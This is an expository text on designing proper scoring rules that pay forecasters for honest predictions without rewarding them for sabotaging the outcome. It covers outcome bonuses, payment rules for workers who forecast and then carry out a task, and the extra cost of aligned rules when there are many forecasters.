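The three-outcome result depends on the forecaster being able to change the probabilities in any way. If she can only do damage, by moving probability from a better outcome to a worse one, the payments must still rise with utility but don't need to lie on a straight line. The company can then again reward her for an honest report of all three probabilities.

It could start from the quadratic rule, which Oesterheld and colleagues use in a form that allows any number of outcomes. The rule pays twice the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. For any given report, the payments for two outcomes differ by at most 2, so adding bonuses of 4 for finishing on time, 2 for finishing late and 0 for cancellation ensures that a better outcome never pays less than a worse one. With these bonuses, a forecaster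 who is sure that the project will be late earns 3 by saying so and 1.48 by reporting the gamble, a 40% chance of finishing on time and a 60% chance of cancellation. A forecaster who believes in the gamble expects 2.12 if she reports it and 0.60 if she reports that the project is certain to be late.

This works only if the company is right about what she can do. Calling off the risky push would make lateness more likely by reducing the chances of both cancellation and on-time delivery, so it isn't pure damage. If she could do this, and the result was a 95% chance of lateness and a 5% chance of cancellation, she would raise her expected payment from 2.12 to about 2.8 at the company's expense. The model by Bacon and colleagues has a more natural restriction, under which a worker can slow down but can't finish faster than her best effort allows. The company then only has to ensure that finishing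 later never pays more. Shi and colleagues also find that restricting the possible actions allows a wider range of aligned rules.

It also helps if the forecaster can't do harm in very small amounts. The first step of the three-outcome proof relied on an act that reduced the company's utility by almost nothing. Suppose the company pays her $50 per unit of utility and every harmful act available to her would reduce its utility by at least one unit. Any such act would cost her at least $50, so the company can safely add a strictly proper score worth between $0 and $50 for the full set of probabilities. Boeken and colleagues prove a version of this for forecasts that guide a decision, where the principal knows that any two options differ in expected utility by more than some minimum. They suggest this assumption may be reasonable for a choice such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign.

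If harmful acts are costly for the forecaster, even an ordinary strictly proper rule may be safe at low stakes, as in the earlier example of the hidden bug. Low stakes can also help the divided board, provided that both helping and obstructing the merger are costly. But low stakes weaken the incentive. The largest quadratic rule that is safe in the bug example pays up to $600, yet it provides an incentive of only $150 by the erratum's measure.

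Charging forecasters helps with the cost of paying people after a failure, but not with the first three limits, whose proofs also hold for negative payments. The company can subtract the same entry fee from every payment, so that optimistic forecasters owe money when the project fails, without changing which report or act is best for them. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow such a charge in their model, but their expert can't refuse the deal.

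If forecasters can refuse to take part, an entry fee deters the pessimists first, because an aligned rule pays least to those who expect the worst. Under the formula that pays 50 + m × utility − m²/2, a $58 fee would deter everyone who expects the project to be worth less than 4. The company could infer from their refusal that something was wrong, but not whether they expected a delay or a cancellation.

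## Building a scoring rule that never favours the bad outcome

A company that knows it wants its launch to succeed can safely buy forecasts from people who are able to wreck the launch. Shi and colleagues characterised all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned. With two outcomes, these are the rules whose curve G never slopes down. The company doesn't have to look for a new curve, because it can repair an ordinary rule in three steps:

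1. Choose a strictly proper rule with bounded payments, such as the quadratic rule.
2. Work out the payment gap for every report the forecaster could make, and find the most negative one.
3. Promise her an outcome bonus of that size if the good outcome occurs, whatever she reported.

The most negative gap then becomes zero, and every other gap is at least zero. The company doesn't have to catch anyone causing harm. As *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out, the principal in this setting only observes the outcome and pays.

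Honesty remains optimal with the bonus, because the bonus depends only on the outcome and not on the forecaster's report. For this reason, Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* includes a free constant for each outcome in both the quadratic and the logarithmic rule. The bonus may well change p, since it is meant to influence what she does. But once she has decided what to do, she still earns most by reporting the resulting probability.

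### The quadratic rule with a bonus

Let r again be the reported probability of the good outcome. The quadratic rule pays 2r − r² if the launch succeeds (the same as 1 − (1 − r)²) and 1 − r² if it fails, so the gap is 2r − 1. The gap is lowest at r = 0, where it is −1. A bonus of 1 is therefore enough, and the payments become

1 + 2r − r² if the good outcome occurs, and

1 − r² if the bad outcome occurs.

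The payment for a success now exceeds the payment for a failure by 2r, which is never negative. On the $1,000 scale, the engineer who reported a 0.9 chance of failure receives $1,190 if the launch succeeds and $990 if it fails. Hiding the bug used to raise her expected pay by $200, but now lowers it by $50. The effort and risk of hiding it are equivalent to losing another $150.

She also can't gain by planning the sabotage before she reports. An honest forecaster now expects G(p) = 1 + p², which rises with p, the probability of success. If she believes that probability is 0.7, she expects $1,490. If she decides to wreck the launch and reports certain failure, she receives $1,000, which is $490 less. Under the ordinary rule, the same plan gained her $210.

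The new rule also rewards help. If she raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.7, her expected payment increases by $240. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* uses "principal-aligned" for rules that encourage beneficial acts in this way, beyond removing the reward for harm. But a forecaster who has reported certain failure (r = 0) receives $1,000 whatever the outcome, so she has no reason to do harm and no reason to help. A bonus of $1,100 would pay every forecaster at least $100 more for success than for failure.

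None of this weakens the reward for accuracy. A misreport still costs the forecaster (r − p)², and the week of research from the earlier example is still worth $160 to her. The rule also still provides an incentive of $250 by the measure in the erratum by Shi and colleagues.

Risk aversion causes a new problem, though, because a forecaster can insure her bonus by reporting a lower chance of success than she believes. Suppose she values money by its square root and has no other wealth. If she believes 0.5, she reports 0.5 under the ordinary quadratic rule, because that report removes all her risk. With the bonus, she reports about 0.41. The distortion is small when the payments are small compared with her other wealth, but it always makes her report too pessimistic.

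### Paying a bonus or charging for failure

A manager may not want to hand $990 to someone who forecast a failure that then happened. Subtracting 1 from both payments avoids this:

2r − r² if the good outcome occurs, and

−r² if the bad outcome occurs.

The gap is still 2r. If the launch fails, nobody receives money, but anyone who gave success a positive probability owes money. The three rules compare as follows on the $1,000 scale.

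| Rule | Expected cost if p = 0.1 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.9 | Most the company can pay | Most the forecaster can owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quadratic | $910 | $750 | $910 | $1,000 | $0 |
| With the bonus | $1,010 | $1,250 | $1,810 | $2,000 | $0 |
| With the charge | $10 | $250 | $810 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The bonus doubles the most that the company can pay one forecaster. On average it adds $1,000 times the probability of success, so it is cheap for projects that will probably fail. The company also pays it only after a success, when it can best afford to. (It needs a separate bonus for each forecaster who could do harm, which is why the cost grows with their number.)

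Charging is much cheaper if forecasters will accept it. A risk-neutral forecaster should accept, because her expected payment is p², which is never negative. But a forecaster who believes 0.2 expects only $40, which may not be worth an hour of her time. A more optimistic forecaster expects more but could also lose more. If she reports 0.9 and the launch fails, she owes $810, and the company has to be able to collect it, perhaps from a deposit. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) treats participation as a separate requirement, because a rule can make honesty the best report and still pay too little for an expert to take part.

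A company could also choose something in between, such as paying forecasters a fixed fee of $300 to take part in the charging version. Any such fee leaves the gap at 2r, so it affects only who bears the cost and who agrees to take part.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on experts who recommend a decision helps to picture this choice. They show that the proper scoring rules in that setting amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. In the charging version, the forecaster buys shares that each pay $1 if the launch succeeds. The price per share starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching $1 when she has bought two. She buys until the price equals her own probability of success. If that is 0.7, she buys 1.4 shares for a total of $0.49. This matches the formula, which gives her 2r shares for a total of r².

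Under the ordinary quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports a probability r of success ends up with 2r − 1 shares. If she reports less than 0.5, she holds a negative number of shares, called a short position, and profits from failure. The outcome bonus gives her one free share, just enough to cancel the largest possible short position. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise conclude that their experts must not be able to sell the project short.

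### Capping the logarithmic rule

The construction works only if there is a limit to how negative the gap can be. Under the logarithmic rule, there is one only if the company sets a lowest permitted report. With b = $100 and a lowest permitted report of 0.01, the bonus is about $460. Lowering the permitted report to 0.001 raises the bonus to about $690.

A forecaster whose belief lies below the limit will report the limit, because her expected payment falls as her report moves further from what she believes. With a limit of 0.01, the company can't tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand. That hardly matters for a product launch, but it could matter a great deal for the safety of a dam. The company will usually want an upper limit too, since a forecaster who reports 0.99 before a failure loses about 4.6b.

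Even with limits, the logarithmic rule costs more to align than the quadratic rule. Suppose reports and the forecaster's beliefs must both lie between 0.01 and 0.99. The quadratic rule on the $1,000 scale then provides an incentive of about $240 by the erratum's measure and needs a bonus of $980. For the logarithmic rule to provide the same incentive, b must be about $377, which requires a bonus of about $1,730. The bonus is larger because the logarithmic rule pays more for distinguishing between very small probabilities, which widens the worst gap.

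### Making the bonus smaller

The bonus can be smaller when harmful acts cost the forecaster something. How much smaller depends on which act costs the least per unit of added probability. Hiding the bug costs the engineer $150 and raises the chance of failure by 0.25, or $600 per unit. If no other harmful act costs less per unit, the company can leave gaps as low as −$600 and pay a bonus of $400 instead of $1,000. But if she could also raise the chance of failure by 0.05 at a cost of $10, that act would cost only $200 per unit, and the bonus would have to be $800.

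The bonus is set at $400 in case the project's prospects change after the forecast. Suppose the engineer believes that success has a probability of 0.25, and plans from the start to hide the bug and report certain failure. Without a bonus, the plan gains her $187.50. A $150 bonus would reduce the gain to $150, which is what hiding the bug costs her. Now suppose she honestly reported certain failure and the project then recovered. Hiding the bug would then bring her $250, and only the full $400 bonus would remove the profit. A company that collects forecasts months before a launch should therefore offer the full $400.

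The cost of acting can protect a market as well as a single forecaster. Di's *Costly Actions, External Incentives and Prediction Markets* studies a two-round market in which acting costs some traders more than others. If the costs lie within a suitable range, the market is incentive compatible whatever its opening estimate.

The company can also restrict the range of reports. If the lowest permitted report under the quadratic rule is a, the worst gap is 2a − 1 and the bonus is 1 − 2a. A limit of 0.2 reduces the bonus to $600. If every harmful act also costs at least $600 per unit of probability, the company needs no bonus. But the forecasters with the most alarming news, those who believe the probability is below 0.2, will all report 0.2.

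Existing pay can also serve as the outcome bonus. If each engineer already receives $1,000 when the product ships, the company only needs to add the ordinary quadratic rule. Boutilier similarly handles experts who care about the principal's decision by adding their private interest to the payment and requiring the total to be a proper score. By the same accounting, an engineer who would gain $300 from a failure, perhaps because she holds shares in a competitor, needs a bonus of $1,300 instead of $1,000.

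A company that only needs to know whether success is more likely than not can use a much simpler rule. It offers the forecaster a choice between $500 for certain and a contract that pays $1,000 if the launch succeeds. She takes the contract if she believes the probability of success is above 0.5. The $500 doesn't depend on the outcome and the contract pays only for success, so neither option rewards her for making the launch fail.

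This choice also rewards research well. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 expects $500. If a week of research is equally likely to move her to 0.9 or 0.1, she expects $900 at 0.9 and takes the safe $500 at 0.1, an average of $700. The research is worth $200 to her, compared with $160 under the aligned quadratic rule, which can cost the company twice as much. But the company learns only which side of 0.5 she is on. She has no reason to distinguish 0.6 from 0.9, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

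### Three or more ranked outcomes

For the project that can finish on time, finish late or be cancelled, the earlier repair added bonuses of 4, 2 and 0 to the quadratic rule for several outcomes:

payment = 2r_ω − Σr²,

where r_ω is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and Σr² is the sum of the squares of all her reported probabilities.

The bonuses must offset the largest differences in payment, which arise when she reports an outcome as certain. Without the bonuses, she would earn 2 more from cancellation than from lateness if she had reported certain cancellation, and 2 more from lateness than from finishing on time if she had reported certain lateness. The bonus for each outcome must therefore be 2 more than the bonus for the next worse one. These bonuses deter any act that only moves probability from a better outcome to a worse one, even if she planned it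 before reporting.

The bonuses grow quickly with the number of outcomes. With n outcomes, the best one needs a bonus of 2(n − 1). Forecasting which of ten weeks a project will finish in therefore requires a top bonus of 18, although the rule's own payments only range from −1 to 1. Asking a series of yes-or-no questions and applying the aligned two-outcome rule to each is cheaper. For the project, the questions would be whether it will finish at all and whether it will finish on time. The bonuses are then 2 for finishing on time, 1 for finishing late and 0 for cancellation, and the two answers still determine all three probabilities. Ten possible weeks would take nine questions and a total bonus of 9, which is no more than the maximum combined payment from the nine ordinary scores. Bacon and colleagues use the same idea when the outcome is a completion time, adding a term that falls with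 time as steeply as the forecast-based part of the score can rise.

Ranked bonuses don't deter an act that shifts probability from the best and worst outcomes to the middle one. Suppose the outcomes are again worth 10, 4 and 0 to the company, and the forecaster has reported one third for each. The quadratic part of her payment is the same for every outcome, so only her bonus depends on what happens. The project currently has a 45% chance of finishing on time and a 55% chance of cancellation, and she can make it certain to be late. This would lower the company's expected utility from 4.5 to 4, but raise her expected bonus from 1.8 to 2.

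The rule fails in this example because the bonuses place lateness halfway between the other outcomes, while the company values it at only 4 out of 10. Bonuses of 5 for finishing on time, 2 for lateness and 0 for cancellation are proportional to the company's utility and still differ by at least 2 between neighbouring outcomes. With these bonuses, she would expect 2.25 if she leaves the project alone and 2 if she makes it late. But if she had reported that lateness was certain, she would receive 4 for finishing on time, 3 for lateness and −1 for cancellation, so making the project late would raise her expected payment from 1.25 to 3. The impossibility proof implies that no set of bonuses can deter every harmful act after every report while the rule still strictly rewards honesty about all three probabilities.

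Larger proportional bonuses do work in the case described earlier, where the forecaster can't do harm in very small amounts. Suppose every harmful act available to her would lower the company's expected utility by at least 0.5. The quadratic part can add at most 2 to her expected payment for such an act, so the bonus has to fall by at least 2 when utility falls by 0.5. The company must therefore pay a bonus of 4 per unit of utility, which gives bonuses of 40, 16 and 0. If she reported that the project was certain to be late, she would then expect 17 whether or not she made it late. These bonuses are eight times as large as the bonuses of 5, 2 and 0, and halving the minimum harm would double them again.

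### Limited acts and uncertain preferences

Shi and colleagues extend their model to forecasters whose actions are restricted and to principals whose utility is uncertain. In both cases they find a richer characterisation of the aligned rules and a similar result that the principal may have to overpay.

In the three-outcome project, the company saves money by knowing what the forecaster is able to do. If she can get the project cancelled but can't otherwise delay it, the company only has to pay her at least as much for the other two outcomes as for cancellation. A bonus of 2 for finishing, whether on time or late, and none for cancellation is enough. If she can make an on-time project late but can't get it cancelled, the company only needs a bonus of 2 for finishing on time.

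The company doesn't need to know the exact size of its utilities as long as the ranking is clear and the forecaster can only shift probability from better outcomes to worse ones. The bonuses of 4, 2 and 0 work whether lateness is worth 2 or 8. Uncertainty about the ranking is more serious. A late product might cost more to support than it earns, so the board may not know whether lateness is better or worse than cancellation. If the forecaster can turn either one into the other, the company must pay the same for both after any given report, for the same reason that the divided board had to pay its advisers a flat fee. It can then reward her only for her forecast of the probability of finishing on time. But if she can only prevent an on-time finish, a bonus of 2 for finishing on time is enough, and the company can still ask for all three probabilities.

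## Paying a worker who both forecasts a task and carries it out

A company that wants to know when software will be finished usually has to ask the person writing it, who can finish late on purpose. Bacon and colleagues studied this problem because of a scheme at IBM. From 2009, managers there recorded on a "Blue Sheet" how much effort they expected each software task to take. IBM scored managers and workers on these predictions and the actual completion times, and recognised the top scorers. Many of the records were self-reported, and they contained some evidence that workers and managers were colluding.

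The model has three stages. A worker first tells her manager what she knows about the task, or keeps it to herself. The manager adds his own information and forecasts a completion time, y. The worker then does the task and finishes at time x. She can't finish sooner than her best effort allows, but she can work slowly or delay reporting that she has finished. The company sees only x and y. It doesn't know which completion times are likely, so its payment rule has to work for any beliefs the worker and manager might hold.

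The company has four goals:

1. The worker shares what she knows.
2. The manager reports the mean, which is the average time he expects the task to take under best effort.
3. The worker finishes as early as she can, whatever the forecast was.
4. The two of them can't raise their combined score by agreeing to do anything else.

A company can easily reward honest forecasting and best effort separately, but the worker may then gain by withholding information from the forecaster. Suppose a manager forecasts that a task will take y days and the worker finishes it in x days. The company could pay the worker 2y − x, which falls with every day she takes, and pay the manager b − (y − x)², where b is a constant. If the worker knows that a reusable component will cut the task from eight days to five and tells the manager, he forecasts five days and she is paid 5. If she says nothing, he forecasts eight,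 she still finishes in five, and she is paid 11.

The manager and the worker can also collude, with the manager forecasting ten days and the worker taking exactly ten. The manager then receives the full b, as he would for a perfect honest forecast, and the worker's score rises from 5 to 10. Paying both for accuracy alone would give the worker a reason to share her information, but it would make this collusion even more attractive. Honestly forecasting a task of uncertain length is hard, but anyone can finish on day ten by waiting.

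### The rules that meet all four goals

Bacon and colleagues prove that a pair of differentiable rules meets all four goals exactly when two conditions hold. First, the worker's score and the manager's score must each have the form

S(x, y) = f(x) + G(y) + (x − y)G′(y),

where G is a convex curve and f can be any differentiable function whose average is finite. The two people may have different curves and different functions. Second, finishing later must never raise the worker's score or the combined score. If w marks the worker's functions and m the manager's, this means that for every possible x and y

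f_w′(x) + G_w′(y) ≤ 0, and

f_w′(x) + f_m′(x) + G_w′(y) + G_m′(y) ≤ 0.

The part containing G is the tangent construction for averages, which rewards an honest forecast of the mean. Since the worker's own score has this form, she earns most when the manager's forecast uses everything she knows, so she shares it with him. The function f serves as the outcome bonus and must fall steeply enough to cancel any gain from delay.

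Scores of this form then need almost no extra protection against collusion. The sum of two such scores has the same form, so a colluding pair faces the same incentives as a single worker who both forecasts the task and carries it out.

### A ten-day example

Suppose the task can take at most ten days, and let G(y) = y² and f(x) = −20x. The slope of G is 2y, which never exceeds 20, so delay never pays. The worker and the manager each receive

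−20x + 2xy − y².

If a worker expects the task to take μ days on average and forecasts y days, their expected score is μ² − 20μ − (y − μ)², which is highest when y = μ. After a forecast of six days, the worker scores −76 for finishing on day 5, −84 for day 6 and −100 for day 8. Each day of delay lowers the score by 8 points, even when it makes the forecast more accurate.

The ordinary accuracy score, −(x − y)², lacks this protection. A worker who forecasts six days and is ready on day 5 scores −1 if she says so then and 0 if she waits a day. This score expands to −x² + 2xy − y², so the two rules differ only in the term that depends only on the completion time x. Replacing −x² with −20x makes waiting unprofitable.

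The company can still pay the manager purely for accuracy, but only if it increases the worker's penalty for time. Suppose the manager has forecast ten days and the worker is ready on day 5. Under the −20x rule, waiting until day 10 doesn't lower her score and raises his accuracy score from −25 to 0, so the pair gains 25 points. Changing her term to −40x removes this gain.

The scores so far are all negative, so a worker with a queue of tasks can get a higher total by completing fewer of them. Over ten days she could complete two five-day tasks with accurate forecasts and score −75 on each, or −150 in total. If she instead stretched one task to ten days and forecast that, she would score −100. Adding 200 to every score makes them all zero or higher, because the lowest possible score is −200, for a task that takes ten days after a forecast of zero. She then scores 250 for the two short tasks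 and 100 for the stretched one. After a forecast of six days, the three scores become 124, 116 and 100.

With the 200 included, a worker who forecasts y in effect chooses a contract that pays her a fixed sum of 200 − y² and deducts 20 − 2y for each day she takes.

| Forecast | Fixed sum | Lost per day | Paid if done on day 2 | Day 6 | Day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 196 | 16 | 164 | 100 | 52 |
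| 6 days | 164 | 8 | 148 | 116 | 92 |
| 9 days | 119 | 2 | 115 | 107 | 101 |

In each of the last three columns, the accurate forecast earns the worker the most. But the daily loss shrinks as the forecast grows, so workers on the longest tasks have the weakest incentive to avoid delay. The company must also refuse forecasts above the ten-day maximum. If it accepted a forecast of 12 days, it would pay the worker 4 points for each day of delay.

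Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* describes a similar menu that Soviet planners tried in the 1970s. An enterprise chose its own output target and earned a larger bonus for a higher one. It then gained a little for each unit it produced above the target and lost more for each unit it fell short. The enterprise therefore always earned more by producing more, and it also benefited from setting a realistic target. The target revealed a percentile of the enterprise's beliefs about its output, such as the median, rather than the mean.

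### Do people really wait?

Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022), in *Hidden inefficiency*, tested paying people for accurate time estimates in a laboratory with 198 participants. Participants estimated how long they would take to tick every letter S in five tables of S's and 5's, then did the task. In the main comparison, 116 people alternated between two pay schemes over three rounds. One paid 20 Australian dollars minus 10 cents for every second the estimate was off. The other added a payment for speed.

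Without the speed payment, people gave estimates about 51 seconds longer and took about 24 seconds longer to finish, but their accuracy was not significantly different. They checked the clock more often and slowed down on the last table. One participant regretted giving an honest first estimate, saying "I should have just put in a big estimate and finish it slowly".

Some people still paced themselves under the combined scheme, and the theorem explains why. The speed payment was $3,000 divided by the number of seconds taken, so after 173 seconds each further second reduced it by less than 10 cents. Every round took longer than that, so anyone running ahead of their estimate could still earn more by waiting. Preventing this would have required the speed payment to fall by at least 10 cents a second throughout.

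### Splitting a task into parts

A worker may be able to choose whether to forecast a whole task at once or each part separately. Separate forecasts help the company if finishing one part tells the worker something about the next. But under a payment rule with a large constant, she has a reason to split the task even if she learns nothing.

Suppose a task has two unrelated parts that take 2.5 days each on average. Under the ten-day rule, the worker expects 125 points if she makes one forecast for the whole task. If she forecasts each part separately, she expects 156.25 points for each, or 312.50 in total, mostly because she collects the constant 200 points twice. Bacon and colleagues prove that she will always split a task with two unrelated parts under a quadratic rule of this type whose scores are never negative. They suggest paying the constant only once, as a bonus when the whole task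 is complete. The company must then be able to tell a finished task from a finished part.

The company can then add a smaller amount, C, to the score for each forecast to control how much splitting it gets. For two parts with mean times m₁ and m₂, splitting raises the worker's expected score by

C − 2m₁m₂ + V,

where V is the variance of the updated forecast for the second part, once the first is complete. If the parts are unrelated, the forecast doesn't move and V is zero.

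For example, suppose each part takes either one day or four, with equal chances. With probability r the second part takes as long as the first, and otherwise its length is independent. Then V is 2.25r² and 2m₁m₂ is 12.5. If C is 11, the worker splits the task when r is above about 0.82. If C is below 10.25 she never splits it, and if C is above 12.5 she always does. The range between those values is narrow, and it is hard for a company to set C within it when, by assumption, the company doesn't know how long tasks are likely to take.

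Bacon and colleagues also simulated a task with three parts, each taking 0.5 or 1 unit of time. In their reported results, the task was equally likely to be easy or hard. Each part took the shorter time with probability p if the task was easy, and the longer time with probability p if it was hard. At p = 0.5 the lengths of the parts were unrelated, and at p = 1 the length of the first part revealed the lengths of the other two. They compared six ways of grouping the parts, running at least 10,000 trials for each setting, and assumed that the worker would pick the grouping with the highest average score.

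With C at −1.9, the best policy for low values of p was to forecast the first part alone and the other two together. At around p = 0.7, it became better to split the last two parts as well if the first had been slow, which meant 2.5 forecasts on average. A single forecast for the whole task scored 2.8 to 2.9, while the policies that split it scored between about 4.5 and 5. Splitting scored higher despite the negative C because the simulated rule appears to have charged more per unit of time for longer parts. With p fixed at 0.8, raising C from −5 to 1 moved the worker from one forecast to three and increased what the company paid her. Once she forecasts each part separately, raising C further only makes the company pay more.

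Bacon and colleagues found no satisfactory way to score the revisions if the worker updates a single forecast as she works. If the company averages the scores of all her forecasts, she can submit many just before she finishes to raise her average. If it allows forecasts only at fixed intervals, she may slow down to fit in another one.

### Effort, risk and unfinished work

The theorem assumes that the worker doesn't mind working at her best, or that her ordinary pay already makes it worthwhile. In the ten-day example, a worker who could finish in five days earns 125 points if she forecasts five days and finishes in five. If she forecasts ten days and takes ten, she earns 100. She will choose the slow plan if an easier pace is worth more than 5 points a day to her. Changing −20x to −30x raises that threshold to 15 points, but the constant that keeps scores from going negative rises from 200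 to 300.

IBM's Brazilian sales operation had its sales staff forecast their own sales and paid them under a scheme much like the Soviet one. Chen (2005), in *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning*, analysed the scheme for a salesperson who dislikes both effort and risk. Under this scheme, she works equally hard whether the market is good or bad, because her effort depends on only one of its rates. In Chen's numerical comparisons, the firm earned more by offering a choice of linear contracts, each with a fixed salary and a commission. With that choice, a salesperson in a good market chose a higher commission and worked harder.

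The ten-day rule is also a menu of linear contracts, but the company chose the rates without considering what effort costs the worker. Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, include the costs of research and effort, and require that the worker never owe money. They show that any menu of contracts is equivalent to a proper scoring rule, and give an efficient algorithm for finding the cheapest menu that makes a chosen plan worthwhile for the worker. To use the algorithm, the company must know costs and probabilities that it doesn't need to know under Bacon and colleagues' approach.

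Risk aversion also distorts forecasts of completion times. In the ten-day example, a longer forecast is safer because it makes the worker's pay depend less on when she finishes. Suppose the task will take either two days or eight, with equal chances. A worker who values money by its square root and has no other wealth forecasts about 5.3 days instead of 5. If the company knows how she values money, it can correct for this by paying the sum whose value to her equals the score. For this worker, that means paying in proportion to the square of the score. Finishing later still reduces her pay, because squaring non-negative scores doesn't change their order. Liu and Saona (2026) credit this correction to Fang and colleagues in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*.

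Bacon and colleagues also assume that a worker can hide a finished task but can't pass off an unfinished one as complete. In the laboratory, the software enforced this by rejecting any table that contained a mistake. IBM's scheme relied partly on workers' own assessments of quality, which the model leaves out. If a company can't check the work itself, paying for speed gives the worker a reason to hand over code she knows isn't ready.

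## What alignment costs when there are many forecasters

On the $1,000 scale, an outcome bonus for one forecaster costs a company $1,000 if the launch succeeds. Many companies would pay that for a reliable forecast. Giving the same bonus to each of 100 forecasters would cost $100,000. Hanson designed the market scoring rule so that a crowd would cost no more than one person, but this saving disappears if any of the traders might be able to wreck the launch.

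Suppose the company runs a market scoring rule with quadratic scores and an opening forecast of 0.5. Because the payments between traders cancel, the company owes only the difference between the last forecast's score and the opening forecast's score. The opening forecast scores 0.75 whatever the outcome, and no forecast can score more than 1. The company therefore loses at most 0.25, or $250, however many people trade.

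The traders' interests in the outcome don't go away so easily. A trader who moves the price of success from r₀ to r₁ receives

(2r₁ − r₁²) − (2r₀ − r₀²) if the launch succeeds, and

r₀² − r₁² if it fails.

Her payment gap is 2(r₁ − r₀), twice the change she made to the price. Anyone who lowers the price therefore gains from a failure. Here are three trades in a row:

| Price of success | Paid if success | Paid if failure | Payment gap | Bonus needed |
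|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | $160 | −$240 | +$400 | $1,000 |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | −$70 | $130 | −$200 | $1,400 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | $150 | −$450 | +$600 | $1,200 |
| Total | $240 | −$560 | | $3,600 |

Only the second trader has a reason to do harm, and $200 would be enough to remove it. But the company can't offer a bonus that just matches how far each trader lowers the price. With that bonus, a trader who lowers the price receives r₀² − r₁² whether the launch succeeds or fails, so she does best to push the price to zero. At an opening price of 0.5, this guarantees her $250. No honest forecast can be expected to earn more, so every trader who arrived at that price would report certain failure.

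To keep reports honest, the company has to set the bonus before the trader reports. The bonus can depend on the price she finds, which she can't change if she trades only once, but it has to cover the largest fall she could cause from that price. That fall is r₀, so the bonus is 2r₀. In the table, the company promises $3,600 to remove one incentive of $200. If 100 traders each arrive when the price is near 0.5, the company owes $100,000 in bonuses after a success, while the most it could lose on the ordinary market is $250. At a price of 0.9, each bonus would be $1,800.

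The company can recover part of this by charging each trader an entry fee of r₀², which is $250 at a price of 0.5. With the bonus added, a trader's payments are the same as in the charging version of the rule for a single forecaster, plus a fixed r₀², and the fee takes back that fixed amount. The fee also stops traders from waiting for a high price to collect a larger bonus. Once it is charged, a trader's pay no longer depends on the forecast she replaced, so the company is again paying for 100 separate contracts. If the probability of success is p, each contract costs the company p² on average, which is $250 when p is 0.5 and $1,000 when success is certain.

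### Why the traders can't share a bonus

A bonus deters only the person who would lose it. If 100 traders split $1,000, each receives $10 after a success, which offsets a price drop of only 0.005. Chen and Pennock similarly explain that each trader's gain from the desired outcome has to exceed what she could make in the market by preventing it. The company doesn't know who will lower the price or who could hide a bug, so it has to offer every trader a large enough bonus.

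With n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that isn't aligned. Shi and colleagues call this an overpayment result. They assume that each person reports once, that honesty is her best choice, and that nobody expects to lose money by taking part honestly. They also require an incentive of at least c for every forecaster, whatever the others report. Cost here means the company's expected total payment in the worst case. An ordinary quadratic market can meet these conditions for c in total, whereas an aligned mechanism needs at least c × n.

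With two outcomes, the proof is short. Hold the other reports fixed and look at one forecaster.

1. Suppose she always reports certain failure. If failure really is certain, her report is honest, so she must receive at least zero. An aligned rule pays her at least as much after a success, so this report never loses money.
2. An incentive of c means that, for some belief, honesty pays at least c more than this report does. An honest forecaster with that belief therefore expects at least c.
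3. Under an aligned rule, her expected payment from honesty never falls as success becomes more likely. She must therefore expect at least c when success is certain.

All n forecasters may be rightly certain of success at the same time, and the company then owes them at least c × n.

The quadratic market provides an incentive of $250, so by the theorem the minimum for 100 aligned forecasters is $25,000. The company can achieve this minimum by offering each forecaster a $250 bet on success at even odds, which she may refuse. Refusing every time costs her $250 when success is certain, and accepting every time costs her $250 when failure is certain. But the company learns only whether she thinks success is more likely than not.

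The $100,000 is the price of keeping the quadratic rule's penalty for every misreport. Under that rule, the slope of G rises by 2 as the probability of success goes from 0 to 1. In an aligned version the slope can't start below zero, so G must rise by at least 1 over that range, or $1,000 per forecaster. No bonus or entry fee can reduce this amount if forecasters are free to decline to take part.

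These costs are for the worst case, a project that everyone correctly expects to succeed. If the probability of success is 0.1, the aligned quadratic rule with the entry fee costs an average of $10 per person, or $1,000 for all 100.

Shi and colleagues allow each person only one report because people who trade repeatedly may bluff. This restriction doesn't weaken their result, since traders in an open-ended market might also choose to trade just once. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, design markets in which honesty is a trader's best strategy even if others lie. This protection increases the market maker's loss, but they prove that the increase is the smallest possible.

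The cost also stays proportional to n when forecasters can do only limited harm or when the principal is unsure of its preferences. For this version, Shi and colleagues assume that at least one possible act is certainly harmful and that larger misreports always cost the forecaster more. Without the second assumption, they find an exception. Suppose a company may launch a product first in Europe, launch it first in Asia or cancel it. The only act the company is sure would be harmful takes equal amounts of probability from the two launches and adds them to cancellation. The company could run an ordinary market in a share that pays $1 for Europe, nothing for Asia and 50 cents for cancellation. The harmful act leaves the share's average value unchanged, so nobody can profit from it, and the market costs the same for any number of traders. But the company can't learn from the price how likely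 cancellation is.

### Ways to pay less

The company can reduce the bill by changing who gets paid or how much is at stake. The table compares several arrangements, all under the aligned quadratic rule with the entry fee. The last column gives the value of the week of research described earlier, which moves a forecaster's estimate from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1.

| Arrangement | Expected cost if everyone is rightly sure of success | Value of the research |
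|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market, any number of traders | $250 | $160 |
| Aligned rule for 100 people | $100,000 | $160 |
| The same, but paying one person at random | $1,000 | $1.60 |
| The same, with stakes cut to 1% | $1,000 | $1.60 |
| Market of 100, bonuses for 5 | Up to $5,250 | $160 |
| Aligned rule for 5 people | $5,000 | $160 |

If the company pays only one of its 100 forecasters, chosen at random, each has a 1% chance of being paid. Her expected reward for accuracy falls by the same proportion as the company's cost, and raising the payment a hundredfold to restore that reward brings back the full cost. The company also has to draw the name after the event. If it announces the name earlier, the other 99 forecasters have no reason to do any work.

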